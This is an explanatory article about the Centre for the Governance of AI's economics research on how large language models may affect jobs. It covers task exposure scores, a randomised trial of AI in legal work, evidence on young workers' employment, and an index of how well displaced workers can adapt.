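# The Centre for the Governance of AI's research on the economics of AI and its effects on work

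## GovAI's economists and the questions they ask

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research institute that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. It began at the University of Oxford in 2016, left the university in 2021, and now works from London and Washington. Most of its research concerns safety and regulation, such as how AI developers should manage risk or whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. A smaller part concerns economics. GovAI's economists study which jobs AI could change, which workers would suffer most if they lost those jobs, and who would receive the gains if AI did most of the work people are now paid to do.

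### Economics at the institute

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) divides the institute's research into six workstreams, including "Economics of AI", which contains only two projects. One estimates how much of the work in US companies could be helped by large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to write and analyse language and code, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the average company, LLMs could substantially help with 17% of the workforce's tasks directly, and 47% if firms partly build the models into the software their employees use. The other project is a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work, where productivity rose by 34% to 140% on most tasks. Both results concern tasks and don't show how many clerks or lawyers a firm will employ afterwards.

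GovAI lists some of its labour research under "US Policy" rather than economics, so the economics heading alone understates its work on jobs. The US Policy section includes senior research fellow Sam Manning's advice to the US Department of Labor on measuring AI's effects on work (GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*). It also includes studies of export promotion and of the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

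For 2026 GovAI planned to enlarge the economics team, with two aims: better methods for tracking what AI does to the labour market, and a better understanding of what makes workers resilient to disruption. The enlargement seems to have happened. In late November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page had at least four economists besides Manning among its two dozen or so fellows and scholars, if one counts a probable match of names:

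- Bharat Chandar, a research fellow and labour economist. At the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Chandar worked with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen on entry-level employment in the jobs AI can affect most.
- Karthik Tadepalli, who has a doctorate from Berkeley and, according to GovAI, wants to design economic evaluations for AI models and to find out how AI will affect growth in developing countries.
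- Tomás Aguirre, who works on measuring AI's effects on the labour market and was earlier a research assistant to Manning.
- Arjun Ramani, probably the former journalist of that name who is now a doctoral student in economics at MIT.

None of the four is among the researchers GovAI named in the 2025 report. But Tadepalli, Aguirre and Ramani are research scholars, a post GovAI describes as a one-year visiting position. The team has grown but is not yet much more permanent, and the institute's best-known work on jobs comes from the smaller, earlier group.

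### Korinek, then Manning

The economics programme started with Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia who had earlier studied financial crises. Garfinkel, then GovAI's acting director, listed four papers under "Economics of AI" in his report on 2021, and Korinek co-wrote all of them. He wrote two with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, one on AI and poorer countries and the other on the automation that Covid-19 had sped up. He wrote the third, on AI and shared prosperity, with Katya Klinova. The fourth, with Philip Trammell, was a guide to what very capable AI might do to growth, wages and labour's share of income. GovAI listed these papers as its team's research, but, like much of what it lists, they came out through other bodies, including the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

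On 1 March 2022 GovAI announced Korinek's online course on the economics of AI and called him its "Economics and AI Lead". His writing from that period is mostly about large-scale inequality. *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2022) argues that AI could save labour in ways that increase poverty around the world, and that winner-takes-all dynamics favour highly skilled people and countries at the technological frontier. It proposes changes to domestic policy and global governance in response.

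By the time GovAI published its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Korinek had given evidence on AI and jobs to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, and had written about market concentration among AI developers and about the transition to artificial general intelligence. GovAI still called him Economics of AI Lead in May 2024. He was probably never an employee, since GovAI said its core team included academics it did not officially employ, and it described Manning, hired in the same period, as its first staff researcher on the effects of automating labour.

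No source gives a date for the end of Korinek's role at GovAI, but the best guess is between autumn 2024 and the end of 2025. A biography from autumn 2024, the Joint Vienna Institute's *Anton Korinek*, still includes his GovAI title. A year later, Frazier, Chandar and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, introduced him by his Virginia post and a new seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. GovAI's list of outputs for 2025 includes none of his papers, and its team page of November 2026 doesn't list him, even as an affiliate. He joined Anthropic in March 2026, on leave from Virginia.

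Before joining GovAI, Sam Manning did research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and worked on a randomised trial of a guaranteed income in the United States, according to GovAI's *Sam Manning* page. He was at OpenAI and OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, in March 2023, when he and three co-authors released "GPTs are GPTs", the paper that made LLM exposure a standard measure. GovAI hired him later, so the first version was not a GovAI product, although the institute now includes the paper in his publication list. At GovAI, he and Aguirre studied how well workers could adapt to losing their jobs. Aguirre notes that this work appeared as an NBER chapter, with a companion report from the Brookings Institution.

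Several of these authors have worked for companies whose products they study. This gives them early knowledge of what the models can do, but it could also incline them to take the companies' expectations more seriously than an outsider would, and readers may want to allow for that. GovAI's funding is less closely tied to these companies. The 2025 funders it names are philanthropic organisations, chiefly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, along with individual donors. The papers and posts appear under their authors' names and are best read as those authors' views, not as positions of the institute.

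### A job as a bundle of tasks

Nearly all of this research starts from the task-based framework that economists use to study automation. They treat a job as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, and ask what happens to the demand for labour when machines take over some of them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave the framework its best-known form.

In an invented example, a bookkeeping office keeps the accounts of 100 small shops and cafés. Each client needs four hours of work a week, which makes 400 hours, or ten full-time bookkeepers. Then an AI system takes over typing in the invoices and matching payments to bank statements, which used to take 1.6 of the four hours. People still spend the other 2.4 hours chasing missing receipts, sorting out odd cases and talking to the owner. With the same 100 clients, the office now needs 240 hours a week, or six bookkeepers.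 Economists call this the displacement effect, and if nothing else changed, automation would always reduce the number of jobs.

But bookkeeping has become cheaper to provide. Suppose that the software costs almost nothing and that competition forces the office to pass on the whole saving by cutting its price 40%. Some café owners who used to do their own accounts will now pay someone else to do them. If the office grows to 125 clients, it needs 300 hours of work, or seven and a half bookkeepers, which is still fewer than before. If it grows to 200 clients, it needs 480 hours, or twelve bookkeepers. Employment returns to its original level at about 167 clients. This is the productivity effect, and its size depends much more on the customers than on the software.

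A short formula covers the general case. Let *a* be the share of the old labour that each unit of output still needs (here 0.6), and let *ε* be the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by one per cent. If wages stay the same, the price falls in line with the labour saved and the elasticity is constant, then

new employment = old employment × *a*^(1 − *ε*).

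With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, the office keeps about 77% of its jobs, and with an elasticity of 1 the number of jobs stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, it ends up with 129% of its original jobs. The same program doing the same tasks can therefore reduce employment in one occupation and increase it in another. These figures generously assume that the whole saving goes to clients through lower prices. If the owner keeps part of it as profit, or the software company charges for the program, the price falls by less and fewer new clients come.

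Now that the books are up to date every night, the office can also sell a new service, a weekly cash-flow forecast, which small cafés could never afford before. If each of the 125 clients buys 0.8 hours of forecasting a week, the office gains 100 hours of weekly work and needs ten bookkeepers again. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "reinstatement" for new tasks bringing labour back into production after automation has pushed some of it out.

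An office can have ten jobs both before and after it adopts AI without employing the same ten people. Someone who has typed in invoices for twenty years may not be the person the office picks to forecast cash flow. GovAI's economists therefore study workers' ability to move between jobs as well as what AI can do. Counting the tasks that AI could help with is relevant to displacement, but it doesn't separate the tasks AI takes over from those where it only assists. It also doesn't account for customers' demand or for services that nobody has thought of yet.

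The public debate about AI and jobs is similar. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts it into three views: AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create entirely new ones, and it could do all of these at once. Tawil argues that governments have reason to start acting before they know which view is right. This is convincing for cheap steps that help in every case, such as collecting better data, but less so for expensive ones. For example, a government that pays bookkeepers to retrain will have wasted its money if the number of bookkeeping jobs grows.

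### Today's jobs and an economy that needs little labour

The bookkeeping example depends on the 2.4 hours of work that the software could not do. Transformative AI, which means AI capable enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might do that work too. The definition does not specify how such a system would work or whether it would resemble a human mind. It also does not imply that people would stop working, since most adults still had work to do after the Industrial Revolution.

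Economists worry about a narrower case, in which AI can do nearly every task for less than it costs to employ a person. If the remaining hours per client fall to zero, the office needs no bookkeepers, whether it has 200 clients or 20,000. New services do not help either, since the software can also write the cash-flow forecast. The two forces that made up for displacement both require some task at which people are still worth their wage. Without such tasks, income goes mainly to whoever owns the machines, except where customers want a human or the law requires one.

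GovAI's economists work on two different problems. The first is how AI will affect today's labour market, where most households live on wages. The useful questions here are which occupations will change, who will struggle to find another job, and what help works. Researchers can answer these at least partly with surveys, employment records and trials. The second problem is how people would get an income in an economy that needs little labour. Nobody can observe such an economy, so researchers rely on models and historical comparison, and their conclusions depend heavily on assumptions. Korinek has worked mostly on the second problem and Manning mostly on the first, though Manning has also written with Saffron Huang about how to share AI's future wealth. Among the newer arrivals, Chandar and Aguirre do work closer to Manning's, and Tadepalli does work closer to Korinek's.

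It is uncertain whether the two problems will come one after the other, decades apart. GovAI noted in its advice to the Department of Labor that some economists expect only modest effects on employment in the near term. Several leading AI developers and other economists warn of large effects within one to five years. If the faster forecasts are right, the same officials could still be setting up retraining schemes for bookkeepers when the larger problem arrives.

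US legislators have so far concentrated on today's jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026), a brief also on Manning's publication list, reviews six bills introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, which mainly aim to collect better data and support training. Some of the measurement would require attributing layoffs to AI, and GovAI questions whether anyone can do this reliably. It also questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if the effects came sooner or hit harder than in past technological shifts. It recommends stronger unemployment insurance and labour policies that governments can scale up as the effects appear. It also wants plans for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labour market, which better data and more training do not provide.

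## Exposure: which jobs AI could change

A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could substantially help with. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated exposure for nearly every US occupation. Economists still use their scores, and much of Manning's later work at GovAI builds on them.

### From task descriptions to scores

The raw material is O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used covers 1,016 occupations and lists 19,265 tasks, each of which belongs to one occupation. It also lists 2,087 broader activities that recur across occupations. Nobody tried the tasks out with a model. Raters read the descriptions and judged how much time an LLM would save, using three labels:

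- E0, no exposure: an LLM would not halve the time the task takes, or would make the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of contact in person also go here.
- E1, direct exposure: with nothing but a chat interface such as ChatGPT, a worker could do the task at least as well in half the time or less.
- E2, exposure through software: the chat interface would not be enough, but software built on an LLM could halve the time. One example is a tool that searches a company's own documents.

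The raters had to imagine a worker of average skill and a model that could read 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. Summarising a medium-length document therefore counts as E1 and summarising a long one as E2. Tasks that needed image capabilities had their own label, which the researchers merged into E2. They admit the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

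The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the remaining activities and some of the tasks. The labellers knew the models well but not the jobs, and they mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, even though one activity can cover different kinds of work. For instance, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

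GPT-4 then labelled every task, using a version of the rubric that the researchers had reworded to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. People and GPT-4 agreed for 80.8% of tasks on whether an LLM alone would be enough. But both gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22. On whether an LLM would help with or without extra software, they agreed for 82.1% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. Raters therefore agree fairly well on which tasks are exposed, but their choice between E1 and E2 varies a lot.

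The labels yield three measures of a job's exposure. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0:

- E1 alone gives 2/10 = 0.20.
- E1 + 0.5 × E2 gives 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45.
- E1 + E2 gives 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70.

The first is meant as a lower bound and the last as an upper bound. The half weight in the middle measure allows for the extra investment that new software requires, but it is a convention rather than an estimate.

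### Four headline figures

Readers often confuse the two figures in the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs* with the two in the version that the journal *Science* published in 2024. The two pairs use different measures, and some of the figures include the invented job while others don't.

| Figure | Measure behind it | Does the invented job count? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of workers have at least 10% of their tasks affected (2023) | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | Yes, at 0.45 |
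| 19% of workers have at least half of their tasks affected (2023) | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | No, at 0.45 |
| 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks affected by LLMs alone (2024) | E1 | No, at 0.20 |
| Just over 46% of jobs have over half their tasks affected once software is added (2024) | E1 + E2 | Yes, at 0.70 |

The *Science* abstract describes in words the conditions for the 1.8% and 46% figures, which correspond to E1 and to E1 + E2 at full weight. The 2023 paper's estimates on those measures were close, at 3% and 49% of workers. The jump from 1.8% to 46% comes entirely from counting software that raters could imagine being built on top of a chatbot, much of which did not exist yet. The threshold for the 19% figure is also stricter than it sounds, since the invented job misses it even though AI could help with seven of its ten tasks.

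Better-paid work tends to be more exposed. On the middle measure, occupations that need no formal qualification average 0.10 and those that need a bachelor's degree average 0.47. Translators, writers and survey researchers are among the most exposed. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, short-order cooks and roofers' helpers, have no exposed tasks. Oddly, barbers score fairly high if every task is weighted equally, because cutting hair then counts as only one task among many.

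### Are LLMs a general-purpose technology?

The title "GPTs are GPTs" plays on two meanings of the abbreviation. Computer scientists use it for a generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and economists use it for a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine.

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions that build on it. AI's improvement was already visible in 2023 and is now beyond doubt. Tawil cites GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks that take an experienced person seven hours on average. On a subset of these tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, at least as good as a human's 83% of the time.

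Eloundou and colleagues could show only how widely AI might be used across occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) now provides evidence of actual use, from four surveys of US workers between August 2025 and May 2026. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI for their job.

The 2023 evidence on further inventions was weaker. It was the gap between E1 and E1 + E2, which was 32% of all tasks by the human ratings. Raters gave the E2 label wherever they could easily imagine useful software, so the gap measures their expectations. Companies have since built many such tools, and the claim in the title looks better supported now than when the paper came out. But the claim is little help in predicting when the economy will change. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to reshape it because firms had to reorganise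 their work around them.

### From occupations to firms

*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) combines the occupation scores with data from Revelio Labs, which tracks how many people work in each occupation at each firm. A firm's exposure is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by headcount. If 60 of a firm's 100 employees have the invented job and the other 40 are drivers with no exposed tasks, the firm scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 on the middle measure.

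The company averages given earlier cover 7,894 listed US firms. The 17% average counts only E1 tasks, and the 47% average adds E2 tasks at half weight (E1 + 0.5 × E2). With full integration into software (E1 + E2), the average was 77%. The 2023 paper also happens to give 47% as the share of all US tasks, but it counts E2 tasks in full. With E2 tasks at half weight, the figure for all US tasks was 31%. Listed companies probably score higher because they employ more office and technology staff than the economy as a whole.

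The method gives an accountant at a bank the same score as an accountant at a sawmill, so it misses differences in how firms divide up work. Labaschin and colleagues also found that scores varied more between the three measures than between firms on any one measure, so how far a company builds LLMs into its systems may matter more than which company it is.

### What the scores leave out

Manning, in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, a post on GovAI's blog, gives five reasons not to treat exposure as a forecast. One is that firms may adopt AI slowly because they have to train staff, change procedures or buy equipment. Another is that demand may or may not grow enough to make up for the labour saved, as in the bookkeeping example. Tasks also depend on one another, so an AI system that can do most of them separately may still be unable to do the job.

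The other two reasons are that most exposure studies judge the AI of their own day, although later systems will matter more, and that new technology often changes which tasks exist. Electric light, for example, made lighting gas lamps unnecessary rather than faster. A job can therefore change completely even if AI is no use for any of its current tasks. Slow adoption would make the effects smaller than the scores suggest, while better AI and new ways of working could make them much larger, so there is no simple way to correct the scores.

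Manning wants researchers to develop better "automation evaluations", meaning forward-looking assessments of how far AI could automate work and what that would do to labour markets. Exposure scores are a broad and cheap kind. Randomised trials, in which only some workers get an AI tool, are narrower and more exact, but they leave out the same five things. He suggests several improvements:

- running much larger trials, on a representative sample of tasks;
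- testing how well AI does workers' tasks by itself;
- adding economic variables, such as cost and demand, to the models;
- comparing firms that get a new AI system early with firms that have to wait.

GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, comes close to the second of these. The last would be the most informative about jobs because it could measure hiring directly, but it needs AI companies to cooperate, and the firms they choose for early access may differ from other firms. Manning concedes in a footnote that better foresight might not lead to better policy.

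### A trial on legal work

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial of the narrower kind, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. They tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product from the same year that looks up sources and bases its answers on them.

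According to the registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), a computer sorted the students into three groups. Each group did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The rotation differed between groups so that the researchers could compare all three conditions on every assignment. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The students reported their own times, and productivity was the average grade divided by the minutes spent. The team registered the trial more than six weeks after it ended, too late for registration to prevent them from choosing their outcomes after the trial.

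The productivity gains of 34% to 140% mentioned earlier are for o1-preview and come from the working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. With Vincent AI, productivity rose by 38% to 115%, and one of the six assignments showed no clear gain. The journal version reports 50% to 130% for the two tools together. These gains look large compared with the detailed results in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Time fell by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and by 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Quality rose on four assignments, by at most 28% with o1-preview and 15% with Vincent AI. For either tool, combining the biggest time saving with the biggest quality gain would raise the ratio of average quality to average time by only about 80%.

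The rest probably comes from averaging each student's ratio, which gives a lot of weight to people who finish very fast. Suppose two students each take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, one takes 20 minutes and the other takes 80, and the quality of their work stays the same. Their average time falls by a sixth, but their average productivity rises by 88%. The time savings are the better guide for a law firm deciding how many juniors it needs.

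These results also help check the exposure rubric, which gives legal research software as an example of E2. A task counts as E2 only if the software could halve the time it takes, and on average neither tool did that on any assignment. The comparison is rough, since the students also produced better work and may have spent some of the saved time on it. Still, raters who read task descriptions may have expected more than the tools of 2024 could do.

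The 127 participants were students, not practising lawyers. Their work with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources, compared with 3 with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement. Two law firms and the two universities paid for the trial, and the makers of the tools supplied them free.

Results like these become outdated quickly. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier trial of GPT-4 by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found large gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a newer trial, which Manning did not work on, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%.

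### Do exposed workers use AI?

Researchers can now compare exposure scores with workers' actual use of AI. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite a correlation of about 0.67 between occupations' exposure and the adoption that Bick's team measured in 2024. They call exposure a relatively strong predictor of use, but a correlation of 0.67 means that it accounts for only about 45% of the variation in AI use between occupations.

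Bick and colleagues later tested several exposure measures, including this one, against their newer survey. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. Depending on the measure, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores suggested, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they work tended to use it more. For any given task, at most 70% of the workers who did it used AI for it. Much of the variation is therefore between people who do the same work, which a score for a task or an occupation can't explain.

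AI companies' usage data are a possible alternative to exposure scores. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, points to a very high correlation between the scores and use of Microsoft's Copilot, and concludes that exposure measures are better than most people think. The correlation is weaker for Claude. *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, compares Claude usage with the human ratings for 586 occupations and reports a correlation of 0.60 for the ranking of occupations but only 0.27 for the amount of use.

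All such data are limited because the companies see the conversation but usually not the user's job. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes this task. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The survey relies on people's own reports, but it is a better test than the company data because it starts with their occupations.

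### Young workers' jobs

Researchers disagree much more about whether exposure predicts employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in records from the payroll company ADP that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service. Chandar reports that it fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs within the same firm, and the figure is 16% in a November 2025 version of the study. They found no clear effect on older workers. The decline also appeared outside the technology sector. It appeared in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it as an assistant.

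Critics doubt that AI was the cause. In its 2026 review, Brookings considers claims of harm to particular groups premature. It cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that the timing fits rising interest rates better. The comparison within firms answers part of this objection, because it removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. It would not remove the effect of interest rates if firms short of money stopped hiring junior programmers but still needed junior receptionists.

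Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. In Britain, entry-level hiring has fallen in exposed firms and occupations, but in Denmark it was no different at firms that had adopted AI than at firms that hadn't. In US survey data, unemployment even rose less in the more exposed occupations, though the sample is too small to be very informative about workers in their early twenties.

Chandar argues that if the scores predict employment changes, this is evidence that they measure something real. That is right only if AI caused the changes, since exposed jobs also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. He acknowledges that his team had no experiment, and he thinks the effect on total employment is small so far. AI has probably reduced some junior hiring in the United States, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 13% to it. Chandar suggests a cleaner test, in which an AI company would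 offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and track their hiring.

### Scores from 2023 in 2026

Manning and Aguirre still rely on the 2023 ratings, and Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same researchers' classification of tasks for its forecasts. Tawil quotes the 46% figure in discussing how much current models could disrupt work. But the raters assumed a model that could not read a long report or look up last week's news. Ordinary chat products can now do both, which moves many tasks from E2 to E1. If three of the five E2 tasks in the invented job moved, its score on E1 alone would rise from 0.20 to 0.50 and its middle score from 0.45 to 0.60, while E1 + E2 would stay at 0.70.

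The 1.8% figure is therefore badly out of date as a measure of what a chatbot can do for workers. The 46% figure is less out of date because it already included software that didn't exist yet, but it is too low if AI can now help with tasks that the raters marked E0. None of the measures would show AI progressing from helping with a task to taking it over.

The ranking of occupations has probably lasted better than the percentages, since translators remain more exposed than dishwashers. This makes the scores more reliable for comparing groups of jobs than for estimating how much of the economy AI could change. The AI company Cohere (2026) treats them as "a starting point rather than a final answer". New ratings would not be hard to produce, since GPT-4 labelled the whole database in 2023 and a current model could do the same with an updated rubric. Having people who do these jobs check the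 ratings would take more effort. Eloundou and colleagues named this as important future work in 2023.

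## Adaptive capacity: which workers would be hurt most by losing their jobs

Web designers have a higher exposure score than secretaries, but they would probably find it easier to get through a layoff. To measure this difference, Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers in an occupation could manage a job transition if they lost their jobs. The index does not predict who will lose a job. It covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of US workers.

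### What helps people after a layoff

Economists have studied displaced workers for decades, often after plant closures and mass layoffs, and have found that income can stay unstable for 15 to 20 years. From this research Manning and Aguirre chose four factors, partly because data on them exist for most occupations:

- Savings. Chetty found that people with more liquid savings are in less financial distress after losing a job and can search for longer. The index uses the median wealth in each occupation, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
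- Transferable skills. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston found that workers whose skills were ten percentage points more transferable had earnings losses 1% to 4% smaller.
- Local job density. Athey and colleagues found that displaced workers in thinly populated parts of Sweden lost substantially more earnings than those in dense areas, even after allowing for many other differences.
- Age. Farber found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be back in work than those aged 35 to 44. The index uses the share of an occupation's workers who are 55 or over.

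Savings make unemployment easier to bear but probably do little to raise later pay, so they help in a narrower way than the other three factors. Card and colleagues found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer for work but did not noticeably raise their next wage.

### From four measurements to one score

Skills are the hardest of the four to measure. Manning and Aguirre compare an occupation's O*NET skill and activity ratings with those of every other occupation, which gives a similarity score for each pair. They then average the scores, giving more weight to occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to be large in 2034:

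transferability = sum of (similarity × projected employment) ÷ sum of projected employment.

Suppose there were only two other occupations, one with 300,000 projected jobs and a similarity of 0.9, and the other with 100,000 projected jobs and a similarity of 0.5. Transferability would be (270,000 + 50,000) ÷ 400,000 = 0.8.

The four measurements come in different units, so Manning and Aguirre put them on one scale. They replace the most extreme values with less extreme ones, then convert each measurement to a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. They reverse the sign for age, because a large share of older workers lowers adaptive capacity. Then they average the four scores, weighting them equally.

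An invented occupation might score +1.0 for savings, −0.5 for skills, +0.3 for job density and, after the reversal, −0.8 for age. The average is (1.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0. Its workers have good savings, but they are older than most and their skills are harder to use elsewhere, and these cancel out in the index.

The last step turns the average into a percentile. If 48% of workers are in occupations with an average below zero, the invented occupation gets a score of 0.48. The final score is therefore only a ranking. About a quarter of workers will always be in the bottom quarter, however rich or poor the country is, and the score doesn't measure how much a layoff would hurt them.

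### Most exposed workers are relatively well placed

Exposure and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.502, so workers in more exposed occupations tend to be better able to cope. Of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, in what Manning and Aguirre call vulnerable occupations. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million workers would be in this group.

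The correlation comes mainly from savings and job density, which have correlations of 0.59 and 0.43 with exposure, compared with only 0.23 for transferable skills. Exposed occupations also have slightly more older workers, which weakens the correlation. The reassuring result therefore depends more on exposed workers being able to afford a long job search than on their skills being in demand elsewhere.

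The table shows some of the highly exposed occupations, using the middle exposure measure (E1 + 0.5 × E2).

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
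| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Secretaries and web designers have fairly similar exposure, but they are near opposite ends of the ranking for adaptive capacity. Groups of occupations differ in the same way. Office and administrative support has the highest average exposure of any major group, and its average adaptive capacity is 0.36, compared with 0.73 for managers and professionals.

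*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the Brookings version of the research, reports that 86% of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are women. Differences between places are much smaller. Vulnerable occupations account for 3.9% of jobs in the average metropolitan area, and for between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten areas. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The share is 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle. The largest numbers of vulnerable workers are still in big cities.

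Every office clerk has the same national score, whether in Laramie or Chicago, so these local figures show where the clerical jobs are but don't measure how hard it is to find another job in each place. The real gap between small towns and large cities is probably wider than the figures show.

### How much depends on the cutoff

Manning and Aguirre list the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest adaptive capacity. They don't test other cutoffs on this list, but readers can by adding up the employment figures. Ten of these occupations are in the bottom quarter and account for the 6.1 million workers. General office clerks and secretaries make up 4.2 million of them, or over two thirds.

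Interpreters and translators are more exposed than any other occupation on the list, but they fall just outside the bottom quarter. Raising the cutoff to the 30th percentile would include them, along with receptionists, insurance claims clerks and tax preparers, and would bring the total to about 7.4 million. Lowering it to the 20th percentile would change the total more, reducing it to about 2.3 million, because general office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents are all between the 22nd and 24th percentiles.

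The 6.1 million figure is therefore rough and could easily have been less than half as large. The finding that clerical workers are the main vulnerable group is much more reliable, since they dominate the list at each of these cutoffs.

### Objections to the index

Equal weighting is the easiest choice to criticise, because nothing in the research suggests that savings matter exactly as much as age. Counting savings double would raise the invented occupation's average from 0 to +0.2, while counting age double would lower it to −0.16. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), a published comment on an earlier draft, Northwestern University finance professor Papanikolaou argues that the weights should come from evidence on how much each factor helps displaced workers. He also suggests trying a version that includes housing, the main form of saving for many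 households.

Manning and Aguirre kept equal weights for simplicity and transparency. They report that in other versions of the index, the correlation stays positive and the vulnerable workers are still mostly clerical. These results are good evidence for the overall pattern but not for any one occupation's rank, which Manning and colleagues accept is more sensitive to the method. A small change in the rank of general office clerks could remove 2.5 million people from the headline figure.

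The index's treatment of age is also open to doubt. Papanikolaou points out that younger workers have more to lose because more of their lifetime earnings are ahead of them. A young workforce counts as a strength in the index, yet the clearest signs of harm from AI so far are among workers aged 22 to 25. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that the youngest and oldest workers both lose the most after displacement. They tested versions that include the share of workers under 25, but used only the share aged 55 and over in the main index because the evidence on older workers is better established.

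Averages also hide large differences within an occupation. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects, who get the same score because their occupation ranks near the top. One is 30, has worked across several industries and lives in San Francisco. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. The savings figure for an occupation can be based on as few as 15 survey respondents. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge both problems and say that data on individuals would identify vulnerable people more precisely.

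Papanikolaou's main objection is that an occupation can fare differently from the people in it. In research on US workers between 1980 and 2010, he and three co-authors found that some technologies increased demand for an occupation but slightly reduced the earnings of people already in it, while newcomers with the right skills gained. Older workers and those who earned more than their colleagues lost the most. Occupation scores may therefore overstate how safe the experienced professionals among the 26.5 million are. Findings on education also conflict. Braga found that wages fell by 20% after displacement for graduates and by only 3% for high-school dropouts, while Athey and colleagues found smaller losses among the more educated.

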